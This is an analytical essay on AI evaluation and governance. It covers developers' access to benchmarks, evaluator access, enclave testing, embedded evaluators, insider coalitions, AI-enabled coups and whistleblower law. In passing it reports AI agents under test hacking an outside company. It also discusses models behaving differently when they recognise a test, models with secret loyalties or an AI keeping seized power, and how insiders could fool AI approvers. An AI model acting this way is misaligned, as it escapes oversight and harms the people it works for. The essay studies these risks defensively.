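The dispute over FrontierMath, a mathematics test, shows how hidden funding and access can damage trust in a result, even without proof that anyone cheated. Epoch AI, a research organisation, built the test from original problems that can take specialists hours or days to solve. In December 2024, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved just over 25% of them. Earlier models such as GPT-4 had solved less than 2%, according to Fortune (2025).

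Epoch AI first publicly acknowledged OpenAI's support on the day of that announcement. *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, then complained that many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems hadn't known about this support. They had signed confidentiality agreements meant to keep the problems from leaking, while OpenAI, whose models would be tested on the problems, already had access to most of them.

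Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* later set out the terms. OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems, which it owned, and could see both the questions and the solutions, except for a set of 50 problems, still being completed, for which it would get only the questions. Epoch AI could test any company's model and publish the results, but needed OpenAI's permission before publicly naming it as a sponsor. Epoch AI said the agreement had allowed it to tell contributors that an AI company was paying, and that it should have done so more systematically.

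Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch AI's associate director, wrote in the LessWrong discussion that OpenAI had verbally agreed not to train models on the problems. Other participants replied that a developer could still use the problems without training on them, by running the test on many small experimental models and keeping the designs that scored best. An OpenAI researcher publicly denied that the company had used FrontierMath data to guide the development of o3 or its predecessor, o1.

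OpenAI's access and the publicity gave it both the opportunity and a motive to inflate the score. This doesn't prove it did so, because an honest developer might also want the problems to measure its own progress. Epoch AI's lead mathematician thought the score was genuine but said Epoch AI couldn't vouch for it until it had done its own test. In *A Harsh Lesson About the World of Tech*, the economist Paul Romer objected that OpenAI had used its privileged copy to assess itself.

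Comparing scores on problems the developer had seen with scores on problems it hadn't would give better evidence. But 50 problems are enough to detect only a large difference. A model that can solve 25% of such problems without cheating would usually score between 13% and 37% on a set of 50, so cheating that added five points could easily go unnoticed. Letting the developer see the 50 questions also weakens the comparison, since its staff could work out the answers.

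In April 2025, Epoch AI tested the released version of o3, which scored about 10%. The released model differed from the one OpenAI had announced, and Epoch AI used a newer set of problems, so that gap isn't proof of cheating either.

The contract doesn't clearly count as collusion, because no known rule forbade it. The most useful remedy would have been to disclose the funding and access before anyone wrote a problem or reported a score. Epoch AI now discloses such arrangements more openly. *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* states that OpenAI funded the test and has exclusive access to part of it.

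According to the same page, an update in June 2026 addressed errors in 42% of the problems. Keeping questions secret hides them from developers, but also from the many mathematicians who might have spotted mistakes. An evaluator could let a few independent experts inspect a secret test before using it, though each expert adds to the risk of a leak.

### What evaluators could take

Hurel and colleagues examine the risks of an evaluator's access to a model, rather than a developer's access to a test, as in the FrontierMath dispute. Their framework, published in May 2026 by the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, uses three access levels from *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*.

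| Level | What the evaluator gets | What it allows |
|---|---|---|
| AL1, black-box | Questions, answers and basic documents | Basic checks and a search for weaknesses |
| AL2, grey-box | Some internal data, fuller documents and the ability to retrain the model on chosen examples | Better tests of what the model can do |
| AL3, white-box | The weights, training data, internal workings and development records | Probably the most accurate assessment |

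The framework sorts the risks into seven categories. *Model theft* includes copying the weights and training an imitation on the model's answers. *Capability reconstruction* means learning enough about the developer's methods to build something similar. *Model manipulation* changes the model, while a *jailbreak* gets round its safety restrictions without changing it. The other three are *accidental exposure*, *credential compromise*, in which someone steals a login, and *access persistence*, in which a login still works after the evaluation ends.

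Hurel and colleagues treat permission to change the model as the riskiest kind of access. But they rate even black-box access as a medium risk for theft, because an evaluator could train an imitation on the model's answers. They based the ratings on research, public incidents and workshops, and 39 experts contributed to the project as a whole. They present the ratings as indicative, which is appropriate because few public incidents involve evaluators.

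Meta's LLaMA model leaked in 2023. According to Hurel and colleagues, Meta had distributed it to approved outside researchers without adequate protection, and the full model, including its weights, then appeared on a public file-sharing network. Approving recipients offers little protection if each one gets a complete copy.

The framework makes the developer responsible for all the technical controls, such as protected hardware and logins that expire automatically. The developer and evaluator share responsibility for the contracts and most of the procedures, such as training and incident reports. The framework assigns no control to the evaluator alone. That makes sense for the developer's own computers, but the evaluator also has to protect its questions, its records of the model's answers and its employees' laptops.

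METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes how METR assigns information to six confidentiality levels, from public to restricted even within the organisation. This mainly protects against careless leaks, but it also limits what any one malicious employee can learn.

The framework ranks permission to change the model as the greatest risk, but its list of controls has no entry for model manipulation. A simple control would be to let the evaluator alter a separate copy of the model inside the developer's protected system. The developer would delete that copy after the test and never release it or train another model from it.

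Google supported the project, and people from frontier developers took part in the workshops. The paper says its views don't necessarily represent Google's. Its categories cover ways access could harm a developer or help an attacker, but not ways a developer and an evaluator could mislead the public. This is a limit of its scope and doesn't show that Google influenced it. Still, some of its controls could help a developer suppress bad news. One suggested contract term would require evaluators to report dangerous capabilities to the developer within a set number of hours. If a public authority received the report at the same time, the developer couldn't conceal it.

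### Tests inside protected hardware

Ordinary testing forces one side to trust the other. If the institute sends its questions over the internet, the developer can record them. If the developer hands over the model, the institute can copy it. A trusted execution environment, also called a secure enclave, could protect both. In the three-party example, an evaluation might work like this:

1. The developer and the institute agree on a test program, and each side's engineers read its code.
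2. The developer encrypts the weights with one key, and the institute encrypts the questions with another.
3. The cloud operator starts the program in a protected area of its hardware, which produces an attestation.
4. Each side checks that the attestation matches the agreed program, then sends its key into the protected area.
5. The program runs the test and releases a signed report containing the score, the hash of the model and the hash of the test set.
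6. The program erases both keys and the unencrypted files.

The institute never receives the weights, and the developer never sees the questions. Before the test, each side has to approve several things.

| | The institute checks that | The developer checks that |
|---|---|---|
| Program | It can't send the questions to the developer | It can't send out the weights |
| Model | The hash will identify the version that customers get | The file contains only the version it agreed to test |
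| Settings | The model has enough time and tools to show its abilities | The test stays within the agreed limits |
| Report | It has enough detail to interpret the score | It contains no dangerous answers or trade secrets |

The limit on the report matters most for preventing theft. A score out of 100 contains less than 7 bits, while the 1-terabyte model contains 8 trillion. Even 100 full answers of 2,000 characters each would total about 200 kilobytes, or one five-millionth of the model's size. The developer could therefore let the institute read the answers without much risk to the weights, but would still need to consider whether the answers were dangerous in themselves or could help train an imitation.

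The developer could also misuse the scores. If it can submit many slightly different models and see each result, it can gradually adapt the model to a test it has never read. The two sides should agree in advance on the number of attempts and report every attempt.

Experience with this design is limited. In 2025, University of Cambridge researchers built a prototype that ran standard tests on a public Llama model inside protected hardware. OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software, tried a similar approach with Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute, using public stand-ins for the secret model and questions. These pilots show that the process can work, but not that it would protect a frontier model from an operator with a strong reason to attack it. Hurel and colleagues recommend enclaves as a control against model theft and accidental exposure. They assign the technical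 work to the developer, but the institute would need its own way to verify the enclave before trusting it with secret questions.

An enclave also puts the weights and the test questions in one place, so an operator who could forge an attestation might get both. The report would prove which file the program tested, but not that the developer later released the same file. To check that, the institute would need another attestation from the machines serving customers. An enclave also cannot stop a model from behaving differently when it recognises a test.

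This design suits a fixed list of questions with clear answers. It is less suitable for evaluators who need to follow up on surprises, read training records and ask employees what happened, because they need to be inside the company to do that work.

### Embedded evaluators

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to give independent evaluators access similar to an employee's. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised the same. An embedded evaluator can see much more than a visiting one, but the company can also influence them more easily, and they become another insider who could leak secrets.

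Anthropic first named the consulting company Accenture, whose AI business, Faculty, would lead the work. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, Anthropic will pay for the work directly, and the two companies already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess. Accenture may do honest work, but a critical report could put its other business with Anthropic at risk, as well as its evaluation fee.

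The arrangement with METR is stronger. On 15 October, Anthropic announced that six METR employees had office space, company hardware and access roughly equal to that of its own risk assessment teams. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that Anthropic can't veto METR's findings. It can require narrowly defined redactions of confidential text, but METR can publicly dispute them without revealing the removed text.

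Not all of Anthropic's evaluators have these rights. The company is creating three tiers of evaluators, with METR in the highest. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit in the lowest tier, needs Anthropic's approval to publish. Every report should state the evaluator's tier, because readers who know only that an outside organisation reviewed a model can't tell whether the company could have blocked the review's publication.

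METR keeps its embedded team separate even from colleagues who work with Anthropic on other projects, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*. This separation reduces the risk of leaks, but it also leaves fewer colleagues able to challenge the team if it grows too sympathetic to Anthropic. METR could reduce the risk of bias by letting a second small team review the evidence before publication.

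On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations. Apollo Research will study whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether safeguards would detect it. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful behaviour. Transluce will examine the quality of OpenAI's own tests. Goodfire will study the internal workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's researchers, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. OpenAI promised the four organisations resources such as source code, training data and unreleased models, depending on the work.

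Critics said this fell short of Altman's promise. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, who said only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees. None could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for embedded evaluation, that assessors can ask to speak to more employees, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements over time.

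The published terms for METR at Anthropic and Apollo at OpenAI show how much "embedded" can vary.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people, for four months |
| Contact with staff | Anthropic encourages staff to share information | OpenAI chooses the staff; Apollo must involve it before substantive talks with others |
| Withheld information | Customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture | Whatever OpenAI withholds for technical, security or intellectual property reasons |
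| Publication | No veto; narrow redactions that METR can dispute | Two reports; OpenAI may request redactions, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |

Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. This is a useful protection because a reported refusal can reflect badly on OpenAI. But it won't help if Apollo never hears about a problem because OpenAI chose which employees could speak.

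Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) adds that OpenAI can in many cases approve each member of the outside teams. The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI, which is a reason to read the article with care, but the published terms support the article's main complaint. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, on the blog thezvi, welcomes the projects but points out that none tests whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments.

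The Gujarat reform took the choice and payment of auditors away from the factories. Anthropic and OpenAI still choose their outside evaluators and can decide whether to invite them back, and neither has accepted an evaluator chosen by someone else. Publication rights partly compensate for this control, and METR's refusal of payment removes one source of pressure.

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Miles Brundage and colleagues propose four assurance levels, from time-limited audits to continuous checks designed to withstand deception by the company. These complement the access levels in the RUSI framework, because an evaluator who can read a model's weights might still depend on the company for every record of how its staff used them. Transluce's first assessment will last about six weeks, so even if it is thorough, it can't detect a change the company makes two months later.

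Evaluators can also have too much material to read. In July 2026, OpenAI agents under test worked together to hack into an outside company, Hugging Face, METR reported in August. According to Mother Jones, the three outside investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had to delegate much of their analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they described as significantly worse than a human researcher's. An investigation like this can miss something even if nobody colludes. If an investigator uses the developer's own model to read the evidence, the model under investigation might influence the findings. Using several companies' models and having people check a random sample of the records would reduce that risk.

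It also helps if the published report shows which evidence readers can't see. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which assessed part of an Anthropic risk report, discloses that METR saw five passages missing from the public version and asked the company more than two dozen questions. METR tries to mark each conclusion that rests on private evidence, so readers can tell how much they are taking on trust, even though they can't check that evidence themselves.

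Employees need clear rules about what they may tell evaluators. In October, OpenAI dismissed three employees for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believed they were dismissed for how they communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed this. The public evidence doesn't show who was right, but Balesni said former colleagues were afraid to speak to outsiders.

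An employee who gives an evaluator evidence of danger may be breaking the same confidentiality rule as one who sells trade secrets. If the evaluator has agreed to receive forbidden material, the employee and evaluator could be colluding, however good their motives. Developers can avoid putting honest employees in that position by listing the safety information they may share without permission, and by letting evaluators interview them privately. Model weights and passwords can stay off that list, since an employee rarely needs to hand over either to report a safety problem.

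## Who controls the safeguards

A developer can list the safety information that employees may share with evaluators, but someone at the company can also shorten the list. Other safeguards have the same weakness, because administrators control approval systems, whoever makes a key controls it, and host countries have power over data centres. A coalition that includes a party that controls a safeguard can change the safeguard instead of having to defeat it.

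Somebody also has to choose and check the person who checks the administrators. In practice, this chain of checks stops at a root of trust, which nothing else checks, so it matters who controls the root and what they could gain by misusing it.

### From approver to host state

In the three-party example, suppose a coalition wants to send the weights to a forbidden destination. Ana and Ben, the developer's two approvers, must sign every export. A fourth organisation, the custodian, keeps the logs and holds the only key to the encrypted weights. If Ana and Ben refuse, the coalition can turn to people with more power over the system.

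| Insider | How they could get round or change the safeguard | Who could check them |
|---|---|---|
| Approvers | Sign a forbidden export | The custodian, if it reads the request before releasing the key |
| Administrators | Create false approver accounts or remove the signature check | The custodian, if it keeps its own list of approvers |
| Chief executive | Replace the administrators, rewrite the rules or dismiss the custodian | The board, and the institute if dismissing the custodian needs its consent |
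| Hardware vendor | Sign new chip software that ignores the rules | Outside engineers who inspect the software before the operator installs it |
| Host state | Order the others to cooperate, or seize the site | Courts, the legislature and partner states that hold part of the key |

A vendor's signing key is especially powerful because machines everywhere accept it. In 2023, hackers whom Microsoft linked to China used one of the company's signing keys to forge logins and read email at 22 organisations. Microsoft never established how they got the key. The US State Department discovered the intrusion because it kept detailed logs of access to its mailboxes. Customers can't stop machines from accepting a vendor's key, but their own logs may reveal that someone has misused it.

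A government can also ask the vendor to use the key. In 2016, a US court ordered Apple to write software that would remove the limits on passcode guesses on an attacker's iPhone. The phone would accept the software only if Apple signed it. Apple refused, and the FBI then found another way into the phone, so the courts never settled whether the government could require Apple to sign.

In Mounk's *Dean Ball on Who Should Control AI*, Ball, a former White House adviser, describes a contract that restricted the US Defense Department's use of Anthropic's Claude for mass domestic surveillance and for weapons that kill without human involvement. The department accepted those limits in 2024 and again in July 2025, but a new official later judged them too onerous. When Anthropic refused to relax them, the department cancelled the contract and declared Claude a supply chain risk. Mounk notes that the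 US usually reserves this label for companies like Huawei.

Anthropic's refusal shows that a supplier can hold a government to a contract for a while. It also shows how much a company can lose by refusing, and a government can always look for a more willing supplier.

In June 2026, the US government imposed export controls that forced Anthropic to withdraw public access to two models, according to Lau, Frame and Lennett's *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026). Members of Congress questioned the legal basis, and a legal technology company sued. The Commerce Department lifted the controls at the end of the month but reserved the right to reconsider. Courts and legislators can therefore contest such an order, but a developer may have to obey it in the meantime.

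The coalition will look for the easiest of these routes. If two of the custodian's employees can install new software there, only its two-person rule protects the weights, even if a release needs approval from four of five organisations. Designers should count how many people each route requires, including software updates and staff appointments, before they add another signature to the release rule.

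The parties can check each other in a circle so that no one person is in charge of them all. The institute could approve changes to the developer's rules, the custodian could keep the institute's test records, and the developer and cloud operator could jointly inspect the custodian. This works only while nobody controls several of the four organisations. A government might do so if all four are in its country, so at least one should be in another country.

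### The argument about AI-enabled coups

The gravest misuse by people at the top would be to take over a country. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar (2025) argued in *AI-Enabled Coups*, published by the research organisation Forethought, that a small group could use advanced AI to do this. The group might be a company's executives, military officers or a head of state who wants to escape legal limits. The argument rests on five premises, the last of them mostly implicit:

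1. People who seize power have needed many others to cooperate, and those others could refuse.
2. AI systems could do enough of this work that refusals no longer matter.
3. The AI systems would obey a few leaders, either openly or through secret loyalties.
4. Those leaders would have exclusive access to AI far more capable than their opponents' AI.
5. Nobody would discover the plan and stop it in time.

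The attempted coup by Soviet hardliners in August 1991 supports the first premise. An elite KGB unit declined to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within days.

The second is much less certain. AI can help with surveillance, hacking and planning, but holding a capital city still takes soldiers and police. Davidson and colleagues reply that a group might take control of automated weapons, or help an elected leader weaken the courts and legislature without sending in troops. The two uses in the Pentagon dispute, mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, both replace people who might refuse an order.

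The AI systems might also refuse, since developers train them to reject harmful requests. But leaders who control the training can remove those refusals, and developers already make "helpful-only" models for testing. A stronger objection is that an AI system able to take over a country might keep the power for itself. That risk should worry anyone planning a coup, but it gives other people little protection. The plotters would have removed the people who could restrain the system, so it might still end up in control if their plan failed.

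Exclusive access is harder to get when several companies are developing frontier models. But Davidson and colleagues think that a small lead could grow quickly once AI systems do most AI research, and that a government might merge the leading projects into one. Governments can also limit access without a merger. Lau and colleagues report that the US government asked OpenAI to restrict its GPT-5.6 models to vetted partners. Such a request may be sensible protection against cyberattacks, but it also lets officials influence who gets the best AI.

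A plot that needs only a few people has few potential informants. Other employees might still notice a sudden change in how leaders use the company's chips, if they can see the usage records.

None of this shows that a coup is likely. If each of the five premises had a 50% chance of holding, given that the earlier ones held, there would be about a 3% chance that all five held. But even a few per cent would be a large risk for something so hard to reverse, and the second and fourth premises could become more plausible as AI improves.

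Davidson and colleagues propose that developers train models to refuse to help with coups, audit them for secret loyalties, protect them against senior insiders, and tell outsiders what the models can do and how the company uses its compute. Developers would also share access to powerful capabilities with several independent groups. Governments would buy AI from more than one developer, make sure official AI systems follow the law rather than individual leaders, and give courts and legislatures their own AI.

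These proposals are useful, but many of them still need a safeguard against whoever controls them. A chief executive who can order retraining can remove a model's refusal to help with coups. To prevent this, an outside body would have to approve changes to the model and use attestations to check which version is running. Government oversight raises a harder problem, because a head of state is one of the people who might attempt a coup. Oversight is safer if the overseers answer to a court or legislature as well as to the executive branch.

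### Fewer copies and more witnesses

Tighter security can make this danger worse. If a developer cuts access to the weights from 1,000 people to 20, fewer people can steal the model, but fewer may know what the leaders are doing with it. In *Locked Down*, Leicht expects governments to take tighter control of frontier AI because the security risks are real. He warns that blind trust in this process could give control of the technology to intelligence agencies or "capricious political appointees", and wants security measures that distribute some of the power.

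Most security planning focuses on threats other than a company's leaders or a host government misusing their access. *AI Security Priorities* drew on interviews with more than 20 experts and leaders, who ranked a national strategy to deter foreign theft and sabotage as the top priority. None of the top ten priorities is mainly about misuse by leaders or host governments, although the seventh, better audits of AI companies, could help reveal it.

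Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) says that involving several countries could restrain any one of them, but that more participants could make security harder. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people. The paper also warns that such a project would be more centralised than private development and could therefore lead to abuse of power.

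The conflict eases if developers separate the power to copy a model from the power to see how others use it. Suppose each person who can copy the weights has a 0.1% chance of stealing them, and each person who can see the leaders' activity has a 5% chance of reporting serious misuse. With independent decisions, the risks change like this:

| Number of people | Chance of a theft if all can copy | Chance of a report if all can see |
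|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.5% | 23% |
| 20 | 2% | 64% |
| 100 | 9.5% | 99.4% |

On these invented figures, it makes sense to let five people handle exports and a hundred people see a record of every large job. The record could show who ran the job, how many chips it used and which model it involved, without revealing the weights. Some jobs will be commercially sensitive, but a developer could let elected staff representatives or an outside body see the records of those jobs.

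Courts, rival companies and other branches of government can also use a capable model through a protected interface without receiving a copy. Giving them access makes exclusive access less likely, but any new user might misuse the model. The friends who reportedly used Claude Mythos through a contractor's login show how quickly access can spread. A developer should therefore make defensive uses more widely available than dangerous ones, where it can tell them apart.

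### When an approver is an AI system

An AI system could read every export request and the code behind it, which would help when human approvers only skim them. Counting the decisions of two AI systems as two approvals adds protection only if the second system catches requests that the first one misses.

Two copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes. An insider who can use that model can also test hundreds of versions of a false request in private and submit one that passed. He couldn't try that many on Ben without arousing suspicion.

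Using different models has limited benefit because they often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) studied more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, when two models both answered wrongly, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. On a question with four options, random choice among the three wrong ones would produce a match 33% of the time. Models from the same company or with the same architecture tended to make similar errors. So did larger, more accurate models, even when their companies and architectures differed.

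*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel et al., 2025) found that models' errors became more alike as the models grew more capable, and that models acting as judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them. An AI approver might therefore be too lenient towards a request written by a similar AI agent.

The 60% measures how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong, not how often a second model will miss what the first one misses. Neither study tested models on export requests, so a developer would have to measure shared failures in its own approval system, which it could do with planted requests.

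Suppose the developer plants 200 false requests, and each of two models misses 20. If their errors are independent, both models should miss about two of the same requests, or 1%. If they miss the same 12, requiring both to approve a request cuts the miss rate only from 10% to 6%. The test should include requests written to deceive the models, because a test using only ordinary mistakes may give too favourable a result.

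One person might also alter both approvers. An engineer who controls a company's post-training data could give two of its models the same hidden weakness, and someone who edits their shared instructions could tell both to ignore a certain destination. The experts in *AI Security Priorities* ranked permission frameworks for AI agents third in importance, but the administrators of those frameworks could alter them too.

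It is reasonable to count all models from one developer as a single party, just as Simmons's schemes set a separate requirement for each national team. For weight exports, an AI approver could be allowed to stop a request and call for human review, but not to provide one of the two required signatures. Two people would then still have to sign any request the AI wrongly approved, and a wrong refusal would cause a delay.

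### Rules for changing the rules

The parties can make the regress less dangerous by requiring more approval to weaken a rule than to act under it. The same requirement has to cover changes to the amendment rule, or a coalition could weaken that rule first.

In Forethought's proposed international project, the United States would have 52% of the votes, enough to decide most matters alone. Major decisions, including releases of weights and changes to the model's basic aims, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founding members. The proposal is a work in progress, and its author expects many of the specifics to be wrong.

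The United States might reach the voting threshold alone. Companies and other non-founding members could buy up to 23% of the shares, but only countries could vote. If companies bought all 23% and the project left those shares out of the count, the United States would have 52 of the remaining 77 votes, or 67.5%. Only the requirement for founding members' separate consent could then stop it from deciding alone. With the proposed nine founders, the United States would need five others to agree, and any four could block a major decision. Changes to the voting rules should need at least the same consent.

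Half of the project's data centres would be in the United States. To protect against an American takeover, the leaders of every founding country would have access to kill switches for the data centres. If technically feasible, the founders would also hold parts of the encrypted weights, and two-thirds of them would have to agree before anyone could decrypt the model.

Splitting the weights protects the model well while it is in storage. Once six founders agree to run it in an American data centre, the chips there must decrypt it, and the host government might attack those chips or try to disconnect the kill switches. Licences that expire unless the founders renew them would be harder to block, but they would still depend on hardware inside the host's territory.

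A delay between announcing a weaker rule and applying it gives people time to object. In May 2025, Anthropic narrowed the kinds of insider threat that its ASL-3 security standard covered, eight days before it activated the standard. The narrower standard may have been more realistic, but outsiders had little time to question it. A company could commit to publishing changes to its rules 30 days before they take effect, except for changes that make the rules stricter.

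How long the delay should be depends on who reviews the changes. If a reviewer has a 30% chance of noticing a harmful change each day, they will catch 30% of such changes during a one-day delay and about 92% during a seven-day delay. This assumes that the reviewer looks at each change afresh every day, which may be optimistic.

A public delay before a change takes effect isn't enough without a named person who must read the change and has the power to suspend it. In April 2022, an attacker submitted a harmful proposal to Beanstalk, a cryptocurrency project, and waited a day, as the project's emergency procedure required. Anyone could have read the proposal during that day, but nobody stopped it. The attacker then borrowed enough voting tokens to pass the proposal and emptied the project's funds in the same transaction. Beanstalk lost about $180 million.

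A public log of rule changes also makes it harder to weaken a safeguard quietly. Each entry should include the old and new text, who approved the change and why, and when it takes effect. Some security rules have to remain secret, but the developer could publish a hash of each one and show the full text to the institute, so that the public would at least see that a rule had changed and know whom to ask.

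### Legal protection for whistleblowers

An administrator may lose their job for reporting that the chief executive bypassed these rules. Senator Chuck Grassley's office says that AI companies' alleged use of restrictive severance and confidentiality agreements discourages current and former employees from going to the government. Grassley introduced the Artificial Intelligence Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025 to protect them from retaliation.

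According to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026), the bill would cover current and former employees and independent contractors of AI companies. They could report weaknesses that might let someone steal AI technology, violations of federal law, or a company's failure to respond properly to a specific danger. They would need only a reasonable belief that the problem was real, and would have six years to bring a claim. Grassley tried to speed the bill through the Senate in late September 2026, but it was still pending on 5 November.

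The bill would help an employee who reports an unguarded route to the weights. It may not cover one who reports an executive's secret but lawful use of a model, unless the use posed a specific danger that the company had ignored. It also may not cover an employee who takes concerns to a private evaluator such as METR, since Grassley's office emphasises disclosures to the federal government. It would offer no direct financial reward. When the host government is part of the coalition, the employee would need to reach a legislator, a court or a partner state that the government doesn't control.

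California's 2025 law on frontier AI protects certain employees who report catastrophic risks and requires large developers to provide an anonymous reporting channel. These developers must also send California summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. This matters because a developer's leaders can misuse a model without ever releasing it.

The FRONTIER Act, a federal bill introduced in July 2026, could replace parts of that system. It would require frontier developers to report safety incidents and accept reviews by independent verification organisations. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reports that the package it belongs to would, for three years, override state laws on how companies build AI models, unless Congress extended the period. A co-sponsor's office said that the frontier safety laws of California, New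 York and Illinois would become federal matters. Congress should keep employees' existing protection in place until a federal replacement takes effect.

### Outside boards and the White House accord

On 29 September 2026, six technology companies and President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The one-page agreement is voluntary, and Trump called its approach "self-policing", according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). Each company promised to monitor its models, have an internal team check the controls, hire an independent auditor or evaluator, and make an independent board committee responsible for ensuring that the company fixes any problems.

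The committee could be useful because auditors would report to directors as well as to managers. But according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, the accord sets up no common government-appointed auditor or single testing method. That appears to leave each company free to choose its own auditor, which was the main weakness of the old pollution audits in Gujarat. The people who help set audit standards may also profit from them. *AI Security Priorities* discloses that several of its authors work for Irregular, which sells assessments of the kind they recommend. RAND asked independent reviewers to look for bias, a sensible precaution that governments could also require for official standards.

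The accord's listed controls focus on dangerous capabilities and on preventing models from hacking into other systems. They don't specifically limit what executives may do with a model inside the company. A US executive order from June has a similar gap. It asks developers to voluntarily submit models for review up to 30 days before releasing them to trusted partners, so a model that leaders keep for themselves might never be submitted. Toh (2026), in *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI*, argues that safeguards must also cover risky uses "behind closed doors".

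Independent directors can struggle to use their formal powers. In November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive, saying he hadn't been consistently candid with it. More than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave, and Microsoft, its largest investor, offered them jobs. Altman returned within five days, and most of the directors who had dismissed him left the board.

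The directors couldn't make the dismissal last against opposition from the staff and the main investor. Anthropic has a separate trust that can choose most of its directors, but according to the company's 2023 description, a large enough majority of shareholders can change the arrangement without the trustees' consent. An outside board would have a stronger check on a chief executive if it could tell the custodian to withhold the key to the weights, and neither the executive nor the shareholders could remove that power without notice.

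## Which safeguards work on things that can be copied

An outside board can order a custodian to withhold the key to a model's weights, but the order does nothing about an unencrypted copy that someone already has. A sceptic could object in the same way to most safeguards that come from vaults and missile sites:

1. Custody protects a thing because only one party can hold it at a time, its owner notices when it goes missing, and someone can take it back.
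2. Digital files have none of these properties.
3. The valuable assets in AI are digital files.
4. Custody therefore can't protect them.

The opening premise is too strong. Someone could also have copied the codes that locked American nuclear weapons in Europe without being noticed, but keeping those codes from the host countries still gave protection.

Safeguards for things that can be copied have to act almost entirely before anyone makes the first copy. If thieves have a 1% chance a year of stealing a store of gold, and the police would recover 80% of it, the owner's expected loss is 0.2% of the gold a year. If the same thieves have a 1% chance a year of copying a secret, the police can't reduce that 1%, and the owner may never learn of the theft.

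The claims about files also need testing separately for each asset, because chips aren't files and engineers can give some files a few of the properties of a physical object.

### Chips, keys, questions and ideas

| Asset | Can one party hold it exclusively? | Does the owner notice a loss? | Can the owner get it back? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Yes | Yes, by counting and testing them | Often, but not the computing already done |
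| Keys | Yes, if they never leave the hardware that made them | Not if someone copies one | No, but the owner can replace them |
| Weights | Only while no one else has a usable copy | Not from the file itself | No |
| Test questions | Only until someone else reads them | Rarely | No, but the institute can write new ones |
| Research knowledge | Hardly ever | Rarely | No |

Chips fit the old model best. According to Ansari, governing compute attracts interest because training needs large sites that use a lot of power, governments can restrict who gets advanced chips, and engineers can count the operations a chip performs.

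An inventory doesn't show how insiders use the chips, but Ansari reports that software can recognise AI training from signs such as power use and network traffic, with 95% accuracy across ten model designs. That figure applies when users cooperate. Nobody has systematically tested the software against people who disguise their jobs, and a colluding administrator at the cloud operator could help them do so. If the 5% error rate is the same for every kind of job, a cluster that runs 10,000 ordinary jobs a month would raise about 500 false alarms.

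A 32-byte key can be easier to keep sole control of than the terabyte of weights it protects, because it can stay inside a hardware security module. Thiergart and colleagues want AI chips to have similar key storage that the surrounding computer can't read. An insider can then use the key only while they have access to the device, which can record each use. The owner can also replace a stolen key, but this is too late if the thief has already copied the encrypted weights, because the old key will always decrypt that copy.

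A leaked test question can't be made secret again, but the institute can replace it. It could keep some questions in reserve, use them once and then retire them, so that a leak compromises only later scores. Writing new questions takes little work if they are simple, but a lot for a test as hard as FrontierMath. This safeguard also doesn't restrain the people who write the questions, since they know them from the start.

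Ideas are the hardest of these to protect. The RAND report *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) examines how developers could protect the techniques and design knowledge that improve AI systems. The same idea may exist in code, documents, conversations and people's memories. Such ideas also lack what the researchers call a natural "size defense", because they are small enough to pass on easily. Experts at the researchers' workshop thought that even an idea as important as the attention mechanism of the transformer, the design behind today's large language models, could leak through an overheard phone call.

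The main remedy Brass-Gershovich and colleagues propose is compartmentalisation, which means giving each person only the knowledge they need. At the second of their five security levels, this is an informal habit of sharing sensitive research only with the teams that use it. At the fifth, nobody works in more than one of the most sensitive compartments, and the measures include travel restrictions and on-site living quarters. If a method is divided between four such compartments, a coalition needs at least four people to assemble it. But Brass-Gershovich and colleagues acknowledge that AI researchers often have to combine ideas from several areas, which strict compartments prevent.

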